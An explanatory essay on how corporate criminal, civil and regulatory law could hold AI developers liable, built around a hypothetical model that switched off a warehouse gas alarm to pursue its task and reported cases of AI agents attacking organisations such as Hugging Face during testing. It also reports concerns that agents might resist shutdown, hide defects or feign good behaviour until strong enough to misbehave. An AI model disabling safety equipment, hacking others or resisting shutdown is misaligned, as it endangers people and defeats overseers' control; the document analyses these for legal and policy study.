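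The court unanimously rejected the appeals against findings of unconscionable conduct, and Justice Edelman drew on Bant's work in a separate judgment. This support was limited. The case was civil, and Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, did not have to prove that the college intended to harm students. The court also did not make systems intentionality the general test of a company's guilty mind. The parent company and a senior executive were held liable for their part in the scheme too, so this was not a case in which responsibility was too diffuse to assign to any individual.

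The theory only partly fits the imaginary release. The developer had a system of condensing test results into two pages and setting the amount of testing to suit a release date. A court could infer from this that the company meant to release models on time with incomplete information, but hardly that it meant to switch off gas alarms. If the developer kept the same system after the first death and a second worker died, a court could much more easily infer recklessness.

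### The Swiss rule on untraceable offenders

Article 102 of the Swiss Criminal Code, in force since 2003, is aimed almost exactly at organizational diffusion. It attributes an offence to a company if someone commits the offence in the course of the company's business and the company's poor organization makes it impossible to attribute the offence to a particular person. The maximum fine is five million francs.

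The rule applies when someone has committed an offence but cannot be identified. Swiss law punishes causing death through ordinary negligence, so a prosecutor might argue that whoever reduced the alarm test to half a line in the summary was careless enough to be guilty. If the records were too poor to show who wrote it, the company would be liable. If they showed that one analyst wrote it, the prosecutor could charge the analyst but could not use this rule against the company. If everyone had taken reasonable care, there would be no offence, and the rule would not apply.

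This gives a company an awkward incentive to find an individual to blame. A junior employee whose name is on a document is an easy choice, even if the real problem was the deadline. Large AI developers keep detailed records of who ran and approved what, so the rule would probably apply to them less often than its wording suggests.

A separate paragraph covers a short list of crimes, including bribery, money laundering and financing terrorism. It makes a company liable if it failed to take all the reasonable organizational measures needed to prevent the crime, whether or not anyone can identify the offender. Well-known Swiss cases against large companies have relied on this paragraph. The oil trader Gunvor had to pay about 94 million francs in 2019, mostly in forfeited profits, over bribery in Africa. In 2024 prosecutors fined the mining and trading company Glencore two million francs and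 claimed $150 million in compensation over a business partner's bribery in Congo.

Even under these rules, somebody must have committed the underlying crime. PostFinance, the financial arm of the Swiss post office, had paid out 4.6 million francs in cash that proved to be the proceeds of fraud. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court upheld the company's acquittal in 2016 because prosecutors had not proved that anyone there had laundered money with the necessary state of mind, and poor controls were not an offence in themselves. An AI agent's actions would raise the same difficulty, because a program cannot commit an offence.

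### Failure-to-prevent offences in the UK

A failure-to-prevent offence similarly makes a company guilty when someone acting for it commits a listed crime, unless it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent this. The UK created the first of these offences, for bribery, in 2010 and added one for facilitating tax evasion in 2017. Another, for fraud, took effect on 1 September 2025.

The fraud offence applies only to large organizations, those that meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million. The person who commits the fraud may be an employee, an agent, a subsidiary or someone else providing services for the organization. They must intend to benefit the organization or, in some cases, its clients. The prosecutor does not have to show that any manager knew about the fraud. To avoid liability, the organization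 has to prove that its procedures were reasonable, or that it was reasonable to have none.

This offence would not cover the death in Leeds because nobody committed fraud. But suppose a junior salesperson, to win the contract, told the warehouse that the monitoring covered all its equipment, knowing it did not. The salesperson is too junior for the senior manager rule, but the developer would be guilty of failing to prevent fraud unless it could justify its procedures. It might point to sales training and a requirement for engineers to check technical claims. If a software sales agent had generated the claim and no person knew it was false, there would probably be no offence because no human had been dishonest.

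Prosecutors have used the offence of failing to prevent bribery against very large companies. Rolls-Royce agreed in 2017 to pay £497 million under a deferred prosecution agreement that included charges of failing to prevent bribery. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) later ended its investigation of individuals without charging anyone. The oil services company Petrofac pleaded guilty in 2021 to seven counts of failing to prevent bribery and had to pay £77 million. These outcomes are evidence against the idea that big companies are always too diffuse to punish, although they mostly came from settlements and guilty pleas.

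It will take time to find out whether the fraud offence works as well. Pinsent Masons note that enforcement of the Bribery Act lagged about five years behind the law, apart from cases that companies reported themselves. The model also does not yet cover the harms people fear most from AI. The Law Commission's options paper included a possible offence of failing to prevent computer misuse, which would be relevant to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but Parliament left it out of the recent reforms. Such an offence would still require a person to have committed computer misuse, unless Parliament drafted it differently.

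An obvious weakness of the defence is that a company may adopt procedures mainly to protect itself from liability. It can write a policy and make staff click through a course without changing how anyone works. In a Pinsent Masons webinar poll, 83% of 322 people said their organizations had assessed their risks under the new economic crime law, but 98% of those thought the assessment needed further development. A court would probably find similar shortcomings if it looked beyond the paperwork.

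For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a safety framework that the company publishes but does not follow when a launch is late. A court can guard against this by checking whether the company followed the procedure when it was inconvenient. Records of a delayed or cancelled release would be better evidence than the framework itself.

### The duty to keep people safe

The developer in the imaginary release would probably be convicted under an existing British criminal law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to run its business, so far as is reasonably practicable, without exposing its employees, other companies' workers or the public to health or safety risks.

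The prosecutor has to show that the employer's business exposed someone to a real risk, but does not have to prove that anyone died or what any manager knew. The employer must then show, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A precaution is usually reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

In *R v British Steel* (1995), the Court of Appeal rejected the argument from *Tesco v Nattrass*. Two of a subcontractor's workers had cut away the supports of a steel platform, which fell and killed one of them. British Steel said that its senior management had taken reasonable care and that any fault lay with a site engineer. The court held that this was no defence, because the duty belonged to the company and Parliament had not confined it to senior management.

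In the Leeds case, a model that could switch off a gas alarm unnoticed was a risk to the people working in the warehouse. The developer would have to explain why it was not reasonably practicable to send the engineer's list to the evaluator or to delay the release until the older equipment was covered. Either would have been a small burden compared with a death. It would not be a defence that no one person knew both things, and this might even count against the developer.

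The developer's better arguments are about the limits of its duty. The warehouse employed the worker and had its own duty to provide a working alarm, though two companies can be guilty over the same risk. A developer that ran the model on its own servers would struggle to deny that doing so was part of its business. If it had instead published the model's weights for anyone to download, it could argue that the warehouse was conducting the risky activity. A developer with no operations in Britain could also dispute whether the Act applied to it.

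Transco is a rare case in which two rules were applied to the same facts. After their charge of culpable homicide failed, Scottish prosecutors pursued the company under the 1974 Act over the same explosion. A jury convicted it in 2005, and the judge fined it £15 million. Transco's structure had not changed, so the change of rule seems to explain the conviction.

Merlin Attractions, which runs the Alton Towers theme park, pleaded guilty under the same Act and was fined £5 million in 2016. A rollercoaster's control system had stopped a train because an empty one was blocking the track. Engineers who did not know about the empty train overrode the system, and the crash seriously injured several passengers. Merlin at first blamed human error, but the judge held the company responsible for not giving its engineers a proper system for deciding when an override was safe. An AI developer would be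 in a fairly similar position if one of its teams knew about a monitoring gap and another did not.

The Act has been the most reliable way of convicting large British companies. Unlike a manslaughter conviction, however, a conviction under the Act does not establish that the company killed anyone, because the offence is exposing people to risk. The Act also deals with physical health and safety, so it would be little use against a developer whose agents stole data or disrupted a bank. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, does not seem to have endangered anyone physically.

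### How liability can discourage monitoring

In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), New York University law professor Jennifer Arlen identified a problem with vicarious liability in particular. Policing staff both prevents crimes and uncovers them, so if a company is liable for every crime that comes to light, more monitoring can increase its expected fines.

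Suppose a company could spend £2 million a year on monitoring that would cut its employees' offences from ten to six but make prosecutors much more likely to discover each one.

| | Offences a year | Chance of discovery | Fine for each | Expected fines | Total with monitoring cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No monitoring** | 10 | 10% | £10 million | £10 million | £10 million |
| **Monitoring, full fines** | 6 | 50% | £10 million | £30 million | £32 million |
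| **Monitoring, reduced fines** | 6 | 50% | £1 million | £3 million | £5 million |

Monitoring prevents four offences a year but makes the company £22 million worse off if the fines stay the same. If the law cuts the fine for companies that monitor properly and report what they find, monitoring becomes the cheapest option. Arlen later developed this idea into what *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) summarizes as duty-based liability, in which a company's liability depends on how much it has invested in monitoring and policing itself.

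The problem could be severe for AI developers because they discover many dangers only by looking for them. A company that tests its agents thoroughly and logs every loss of control will have a longer list of incidents than one that does neither. California's complaint already uses such a list against OpenAI. The collective knowledge doctrine could make this worse, since each new test adds to the knowledge attributed to the company.

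Arlen's argument is weaker where the law treats ignorance as a fault. Under the 1974 Act, a developer that never tested its model on alarms would struggle to prove it had done everything reasonably practicable. The "flagrant indifference" instruction in the bank case had a similar effect. Companies also fear exposure by journalists, customers or their own staff, so the chance of discovery without monitoring may be higher than ten per cent.

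Prosecutors can weaken the incentive by treating cooperative companies leniently. Pinsent Masons notes that an effective compliance programme is a factor against prosecution in the August 2025 guidance, even though it is no defence under the senior manager rule. But companies cannot be sure of leniency, and the case of Skansen Interiors gave them little encouragement to report themselves. Skansen, an office refurbishment company with about 30 employees, investigated a suspected bribe, dismissed those involved and reported the matter to the police. Prosecutors charged it anyway, and in 2018 a jury convicted it of failing to prevent bribery. The judge imposed no fine because the company was dormant by then.

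### Proposals written for AI

The rules discussed so far were written for human employees. Mukherjee and Chang propose using an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people who built and used it. They call this "operational agency" and stress that it does not make the system a legal person. A court would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care.

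They combine this with a graph that links people, companies and AI systems by how each affected the others. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's instruction was lawful, and the agents cannot be sued. The graph is meant to help a court trace the copying back to choices by the user, the company that deployed the agent, or the agent's developer, and divide responsibility among them.

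For the Leeds death, this evidence would help on some points, but its value for proving intent is much more doubtful. In testing, the model had switched off an alarm because the alarm interfered with its task, which shows that the behaviour was not a random fault. The missing monitoring is direct evidence about the standard of care. The model's pursuit of a backlog at the expense of an alarm reveals something about its training, but it does not show that anyone at the developer wanted this or knew about it. The main case studies come from tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, and a criminal court would want a stronger link between the model's apparent goal and a defendant's guilty mind.

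The proposal, like Bant's, infers a state of mind from how a system works. Bant's inference is easier to defend, because a company chooses its own procedures and can change them, whereas developers often cannot predict which goals a model will pursue. The proposal's inference becomes easier to defend if a developer sees the goal in testing and releases the model unchanged.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues for strict liability offences for developers, covering public harm and systemic risks. Courts would then not have to decide what a model's behaviour shows about anyone's state of mind. But Arlen's problem would return unless the law gave developers credit for finding and reporting dangers.

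Florida may be the first place to consider an offence of this general kind. Perry (2026) reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* that on 8 September 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. The plan would cover any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system, including any with "practical control" over how the system is built, released or kept safe. A convicted company might have to pay a fine, compensate victims and accept a court-appointed monitor. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* adds that a court could suspend a company's activity in the state.

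"Practical control" is a sensible test for a divided supply chain because a developer could not avoid liability by letting another company run the chatbot. The plan is much less clear about fault. Uthmeier's office released no full text and did not specify what a company would have to know or intend, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026).

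If prosecutors had to prove that someone at the company intended the crime, the new law would add little to the accomplice theory Florida is already investigating. If they had to prove only that the chatbot helped, the company's internal structure would not matter, but a developer could be guilty of a crime because one user had tricked a well-tested chatbot. An offence of failing to take reasonable precautions would fall between the two, and British experience suggests that courts can apply one to large companies.

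Even a strict version would leave gaps, because Uthmeier's examples involve a person who commits a crime with a chatbot's help, whereas in the Leeds warehouse the model acted alone and no person committed a crime. The legislature would have to define what it means for software to "participate" in a crime when no person commits one. CBS News reported that, without a special session, lawmakers would not consider any bill until the regular session begins in March.

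## Civil and regulatory liability that needs no proof of who decided

A criminal court may have nobody to convict over the death in Leeds, but the night worker's family could still sue for compensation. In most civil claims they could treat the developer as a single defendant, because the court asks what the company did or should have done. Some internal facts still matter, and which ones depends on the claim.

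| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Internal facts that still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by an employee | An employee of any rank was careless at work and caused foreseeable harm | What somebody did wrong, though not always who |
| Negligence in the company's systems | The company owed a duty, took less than reasonable care and caused foreseeable harm | What the company could have found out, and what precautions would have cost |
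| Strict product liability | A defective product caused the harm | Test results and design choices, as evidence of the defect |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares | Sometimes, knowledge of the danger |

Punitive damages usually also require evidence about what senior people did or knew, as in California and Florida.

### Negligence

Vicarious liability makes the developer pay for an employee's ordinary carelessness. In the Leeds case, the careless employee would most likely be whoever cut the alarm test down to half a line. Liability doesn't require that person to be senior or the carelessness to be gross.

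The family may not have to name the employee. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), hospital treatment left a man with a practically useless hand, and he could not tell which member of staff had been careless. The Court of Appeal still held the hospital liable, because careful treatment would not normally have had that result and the hospital was answerable for everyone who had treated him.

This kind of claim fails if every employee took reasonable care. An AI agent's mistake can't substitute for an employee's carelessness because, as Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it. If an agent had written the misleading summary, the family would have to find a person who was careless in setting it up or supervising it.

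The family could also argue that the company itself was negligent in how it organized its work. English courts have long accepted such claims against employers. In *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1938), the House of Lords held that a mining company could not escape its duty to provide a safe system of work by delegating it to a qualified manager. The Leeds developer did not employ the night worker, so the family would first have to persuade the court that the developer owed him a duty. The court would then ask whether a reasonable developer would have compared its test results with its list of monitoring gaps. The two warnings would be evidence of what the company could have learned by asking its own staff, and the family would not need to prove that any one person knew of both.

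Courts in England and most American states rarely award negligence damages for purely financial loss to a stranger, however responsibility is divided within the defendant company. If an AI agent shut down a payment system for a day, thousands of businesses might lose money and have no claim.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless. In practice, such a claim can differ little from one for negligence, because many American courts decide whether a design is defective by asking if a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm. That question makes the developer's tests and internal debates relevant again.

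The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does more to help claimants. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), manufacturers are liable for defects that arise while the product is under their control, for instance because they failed to supply a security update.

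If the warehouse had been in Hamburg, the family would have to prove a defect, the death and a causal link between them. Once they had presented enough evidence to show that their claim was plausible, the court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer failed to disclose it, the court would presume that the product was defective. A developer that cannot or will not produce its records may therefore lose the case, so scattered records give it much less protection.

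Courts can also presume a defect or causation in other circumstances, which Freeman and colleagues summarize:

- The harm came from an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use, in which case the court can presume a defect.
- The product is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, in which case the court can presume causation.
- Even after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive technical difficulty but shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court can then presume whichever one the claimant could not prove.

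The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. In the Hamburg case, it could hardly deny that switching off a gas alarm was a malfunction, but it might show that the worker would have died even if the alarm had sounded.

Under the directive, a company that builds a product and a company that supplies a defective component, such as an AI model, can each be liable for the whole loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business that sells an agent under its own brand is also liable, though only for harm to people and not for money the agent loses.

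Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for business. Hugging Face therefore could not have used it against OpenAI. A developer may also have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Germany, the Netherlands and several other countries chose to keep this defence, while Finland's draft law left it out. The defence would not help much in the Hamburg case, because the developer's own evaluator had seen the model switch off an alarm.

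A directive alone does not create duties between private parties, so this one does not bind companies until each country passes its own law. By August 2026 Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, and eight other countries had published bills. In Germany, the new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A claimant in a country that is late would generally have to rely on the old law.

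Businesses worry that national courts will apply the presumptions differently. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has called for official guidance on the presumptions.

In 2022 the European Commission put forward a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while a leading centre-right member says the AI Act is enough. The withdrawal matters little for a death like the one in Hamburg, because the product rules do not require fault, but it matters more to a business whose systems an agent has damaged.

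### Public nuisance

California is using a public nuisance claim against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. This type of claim suits a harm that affects many people a little, because the state can sue on everyone's behalf and ask a court to order the danger removed.

This kind of liability sometimes requires proof of knowledge. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing that it was hazardous. Because the promotion had happened many decades earlier, the state could not question the people who had approved it and instead proved the companies' knowledge from documents. This suggests that a claimant could prove what a company with high staff turnover knew, even after the employees involved have left.

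Courts elsewhere have been more sceptical of nuisance claims. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not extend to making and selling a lawful product. An AI developer could make the same argument about a chatbot that a customer misused. The argument would be less convincing if the developer was running the AI agents itself.

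### The UK statement on AI harms

Britain has no equivalent of the new EU rules on software. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for AI only when the AI is part of a physical product, such as a robot. The Law Commission plans to review this.

Most English claims will therefore depend on contract or negligence. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its view of how the courts would decide them. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, does not bind any court. It covers unintended harm and concludes that existing law can deal with most of it.

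Its most important passage for AI developers concerns harm caused by software acting on its own. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or the business using the system would be liable for such harm, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

The taskforce is more cautious about companies that build general-purpose models. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that these companies are unlikely to owe a duty of care over unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because customers can use the models in so many ways. The Leeds developer would probably still owe one, because it was releasing a model that could operate industrial equipment and its own test had revealed the behaviour that later killed someone. A developer would have a much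 better defence if a customer had connected its chatbot to a chemical plant without telling anyone.

Contracts will usually determine how the companies in a supply chain share the cost. A business that builds a product on someone else's model may have to compensate its customers without being able to recover the money from the model's developer. But a contract between the developer and the warehouse cannot take away the rights of the worker's family, who never signed it.

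The family might find it easier to sue the warehouse. Some duties stay with a company even if it hands the work to somebody else. In the taskforce's example, a hospital trust using a developer's diagnostic tool could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken every reasonable step. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. The night worker's employer could be in a similar position, so a dispute over which company was to blame need not delay the family's compensation.

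Causation raises harder questions. If nobody can reconstruct why a system acted as it did, a court may draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records. The taskforce also discusses *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), in which several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and scientists could not establish whose fibres had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Harm caused jointly by several developers' agents might be just as hard to attribute, but courts have not applied the *Fairchild* exception outside personal injury.

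The taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous agents without developing the law further. This is in some tension with its main conclusion, because greater autonomy makes the developer more likely to be liable but also makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict, which could give the developer a defence. That defence will depend largely on how broadly judges describe the "kind" of act that was foreseeable. After the summer of 2026, a developer could not plausibly claim that nobody could foresee an agent under test breaking into other people's computers, even if nobody could have guessed which ones.

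### Penalties under AI laws

Regulators can penalize a developer without waiting for a victim to sue. The new AI laws impose duties on the company itself, so the regulator does not have to identify the employee who neglected them.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026, no fines |
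| California's SB 53 | $1 million for each violation | In force since January 2026, no known penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European fines apply only if the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, but diffusion should still be a poor defence. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about a similar provision in data protection law, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority could fine a company without attributing the breach to an identified person or showing that its management knew about it. If the court reads the AI Act in the same way, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for a failure that no executive had noticed.

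The first test may come soon. Like OpenAI, Anthropic disclosed an incident of this kind, in which its Claude model attacked three organizations during testing. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. The companies have a serious argument that the Act's research exemption applies, because both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could answer that the incidents show that the companies failed to assess risk properly.

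SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. If a company breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million without proving who made the decision. That is very little for a large developer. An OpenAI researcher who uses AI agents most heavily would spend that much in about six weeks.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI attack. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators had also removed liability provisions from the bill before it became law.

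New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They mostly punish a company for failing to disclose or follow its plans, and leave compensation for victims to the ordinary civil courts.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a federal bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). California's attorney general is backing a state bill that would set "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

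Existing American law may allow strict liability for some AI work. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that courts should treat advanced AI like blasting and other activities that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. The developer would then have to pay for the harm even if no one had been careless. However, the doctrine does not usually cover activities in common use, and more than a billion people use AI. Running agents trained to hack is far less common, so the argument is stronger for tests like OpenAI's. But the doctrine mainly concerns physical harm, so stolen data may not qualify.

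### Harm larger than the company

Strict liability can make a company pay only as much as it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion is about to release a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $30 million would halve that chance.

| | Everyone affected | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss if the disaster happens** | $100 billion | $10 billion |
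| **Expected loss without the precaution** | $100 million | $10 million |
| **Expected saving from the precaution** | $50 million | $5 million |

The precaution is worth its cost for society as a whole, but the developer would spend $30 million to save itself $5 million. The developer's assets effectively cap its liability, and a court cannot raise that cap by awarding more after the disaster. Managers may still buy the precaution because they care about the victims or do not want to lose the company, so the figures describe only the financial incentive.

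Something like this happened to the victims of Pacific Gas and Electric's fires. The bankrupt company agreed to pay about half of their settlement in its own shares, and the trust that distributes the money has paid them roughly 70% of what it decided they were owed.

A company can make the problem worse by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, because a parent company does not normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts. Claimants can still sue the parent if it was itself at fault. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the British parent of a mining company over pollution, because the parent had arguably taken responsibility for environmental standards at the mine. Claimants could make the same argument against a developer whose chief executive approves releases for the whole group.

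Settlements also limit accountability, because claimants get their money sooner but the public may never learn what the company knew. The paint companies in *ConAgra* settled for $305 million in 2019, after a trial judge had originally ordered them to pay $1.15 billion. The EU directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their higher courts, but this doesn't reveal the terms of private settlements. Under the AI Act, the Commission can similarly close a matter by accepting a developer's binding promise to reduce a risk.

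### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a way around the asset limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Because a court cannot collect after a catastrophe, Weil would have courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, when the developer can still pay. The damages would reflect the larger risk the developer took, and courts could award them even if it had shown no malice or recklessness. Diffusion would then matter much less, because the claimant would not have to prove what senior people knew.

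In the example, $90 million of the expected harm falls on people the developer could never compensate. Suppose the same flaw also has a one in 20 chance of causing a minor accident. Punitive damages of $1.8 billion for that accident would cost the developer $90 million on average, which equals the expected harm it could never compensate. If the $30 million precaution halved both risks, it would save the developer $45 million in expected punitive damages plus the original $5 million, and would now be worth buying.

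The obvious objection is that nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one expert put it at one in 1,000 and another at one in a million, the award would differ a thousandfold depending on which one the jury believed. The scheme could also create the wrong incentive if the developer found a cheap way to prevent the minor accidents but not the disaster. It does nothing if the disaster comes without a warning.

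American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. If the minor accident caused $50 million of harm, the award would be 36 times that. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the court upheld a much higher ratio, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme might have caused.

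Weil would also require developers of dangerous systems to carry liability insurance. British employers must already carry at least £5 million of insurance against injuries to their workers. If the developer in the example had to buy $20 billion of cover, victims could recover up to $30 billion. An insurer that charged a fair price would reduce the premium by $10 million if the developer took the precaution. Together with the $5 million the developer would save directly, that covers only half the cost of the precaution, so insurance would strengthen the financial incentive to take it, but not by enough.

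It also depends on insurers being able to judge the risk. They have long records of car crashes and warehouse fires but almost none of disasters caused by AI, and a few very large claims could use up the money insurers have to pay them. Blycha and colleagues think that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents at all unless they also had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

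### Companies run by AI agents

All these claims assume that a victim can find a company to sue. That may be difficult if an unknown AI agent does the damage and then disappears. For such cases, Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company run by AI agents. Its digital certificate would lead a victim to the human owners, who could be held responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

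The proposal is also meant to influence the agents themselves. An A-corp would own money and computing power, which its agents need for almost any goal, and a court could take some of these away if the A-corp harmed someone. Agents that wanted to keep these resources would have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with agents they trusted. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources and disappear. The paper argues that too few developers and users would choose to adopt the scheme, so the law would have to require it.

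A fine would deter an AI agent only if the agent had a lasting interest in its own future. DeBardeleben, who was not writing about A-corps, doubts that giving AI systems such an interest would make them safer, because a system trying to protect its position might resist shutdown or hide its defects. Arbel and colleagues consider whether agents could behave well only until they were strong enough to misbehave, and whether A-corps could gradually take power from people.

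Blycha and colleagues' register would avoid some of this because it treats agents as things that belong to a person or company and gives them nothing of their own to protect.

An A-corp might still be unable to pay for the harm it causes. If a thinly funded A-corp caused a billion dollars of damage, its owners would presumably argue that, as shareholders, they were not liable. Requiring a minimum level of capital or insurance would reduce that risk. Neither an A-corp nor a register would add much in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, because the party to sue is now known.

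## Laws that make a named senior person answerable

If lawmakers worry that nobody in a large company will be found at fault for a harm, they can decide in advance who must answer for it. A named-person duty is a legal duty on an identified senior individual, who answers personally for a breach. The court then asks whether that person did what the post required, and does not have to reconstruct who made each decision. Suppose the chief executive in the Leeds case had a duty to make sure somebody compared dangerous test results with known gaps in monitoring. Her ignorance of the two warnings would then help prove she had breached it.

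South Korea has gone furthest, with a law that threatens senior managers with prison when their companies cause deaths. Britain has a milder law for banks and has passed another for self-driving vehicles.

### The Korean duty

The Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect on 27 January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 employees, and two years later for those with five to 49. A lawyer quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions* said that before the Act, courts punished only plant managers, while chief executives in Seoul neglected to invest in safety.

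The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text, places the duty on the business owner or the "responsible managing officer". That officer is either the person who represents the business and supervises all of it, or a person who takes charge of safety "in a corresponding manner". Much of the litigation has been about the second part of this definition.

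The responsible manager must set up and run a safety system with enough staff and money, take steps after any accident to stop it happening again, carry out official orders to correct dangers, and manage the business so that it complies with other safety laws. If a breach leads to a death, the manager faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to one billion won (about $750,000), or both. A court can fine the company up to five billion won unless it took proper care to prevent the manager's breach. Victims can claim up to five times their losses if the breach was intentional or grossly negligent.

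A prosecutor therefore has to show that a failure to organize safety properly led to a death, but not that the chief executive chose the step that caused it.

If the Leeds death had happened in Korea, the developer would probably not have been liable under the Act. The Act mainly protects people working at places the business controls, so the warehouse's chief executive would have been the likely defendant. A separate chapter covers defective products, but it defines a product as movable property and excludes workplace accidents. The Act is still the best available evidence of how a criminal duty on a named person works in practice.

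### Convictions and open cases

The first results were similar to the British ones. Asia Business Daily reported in January 2025, citing the Korea Employers Federation, that courts had ruled in 31 cases and convicted in 29. None of the 31 companies had 1,000 or more employees; 27 had 50 to 299, and four had 300 to 999. The federation, which wants the law changed, complained that the people being punished ran small workplaces with little money or staff.

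Delay was part of the explanation. In August 2025 the National Assembly's research service found that 917 of 1,252 cases (73%) were still under investigation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. If cases against large companies take longer, they will be missing from early counts. The figures also have the same base-rate problem as the British ones.

By June 2026, courts had given first judgments on 228 defendants, including companies (장, 2026, *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’*). No later breakdown by size or newer count of open investigations seems to have appeared, but sentencing outcomes are now much clearer.

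| Position at the end of June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| **First-instance defendants, including companies** | 228 |
| Prison terms, of which suspended | 107, of which 98 |
| Fines | 75 |
| Acquittals | 16 |
| **Managers with final sentences** | 85 |
| Suspended prison terms | 77 |
| Actually jailed | 3 |

The average final fine for a company was 98 million won, about 2% of the maximum. Only five of the 16 district courts that had tried these cases had sent anyone to prison. In September, the Supreme Court's sentencing commission considered a draft guideline with a normal sentencing range of 18 months to four years for a death, but has not set a date for adopting it.

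Prosecutions under the Act have therefore been fairly effective at convicting managers but poor at securing heavy punishment. Even a suspended sentence comes with a criminal conviction, which a chief executive would presumably take more seriously than a fine paid by the company.

A large business cannot avoid the Act by spreading its staff over small sites. In January 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court (대법원, 2026) rejected a company's argument that the Act did not apply because the factory where an accident happened had fewer than 50 employees. According to The Financial News' *Exception under Serious Accidents Law* (2026), the court counted a company's head office, factories and branches as one workplace if the company runs them as a single business. A business may still be able to avoid the Act by dividing its staff among separate companies.

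### The Sampyo acquittals

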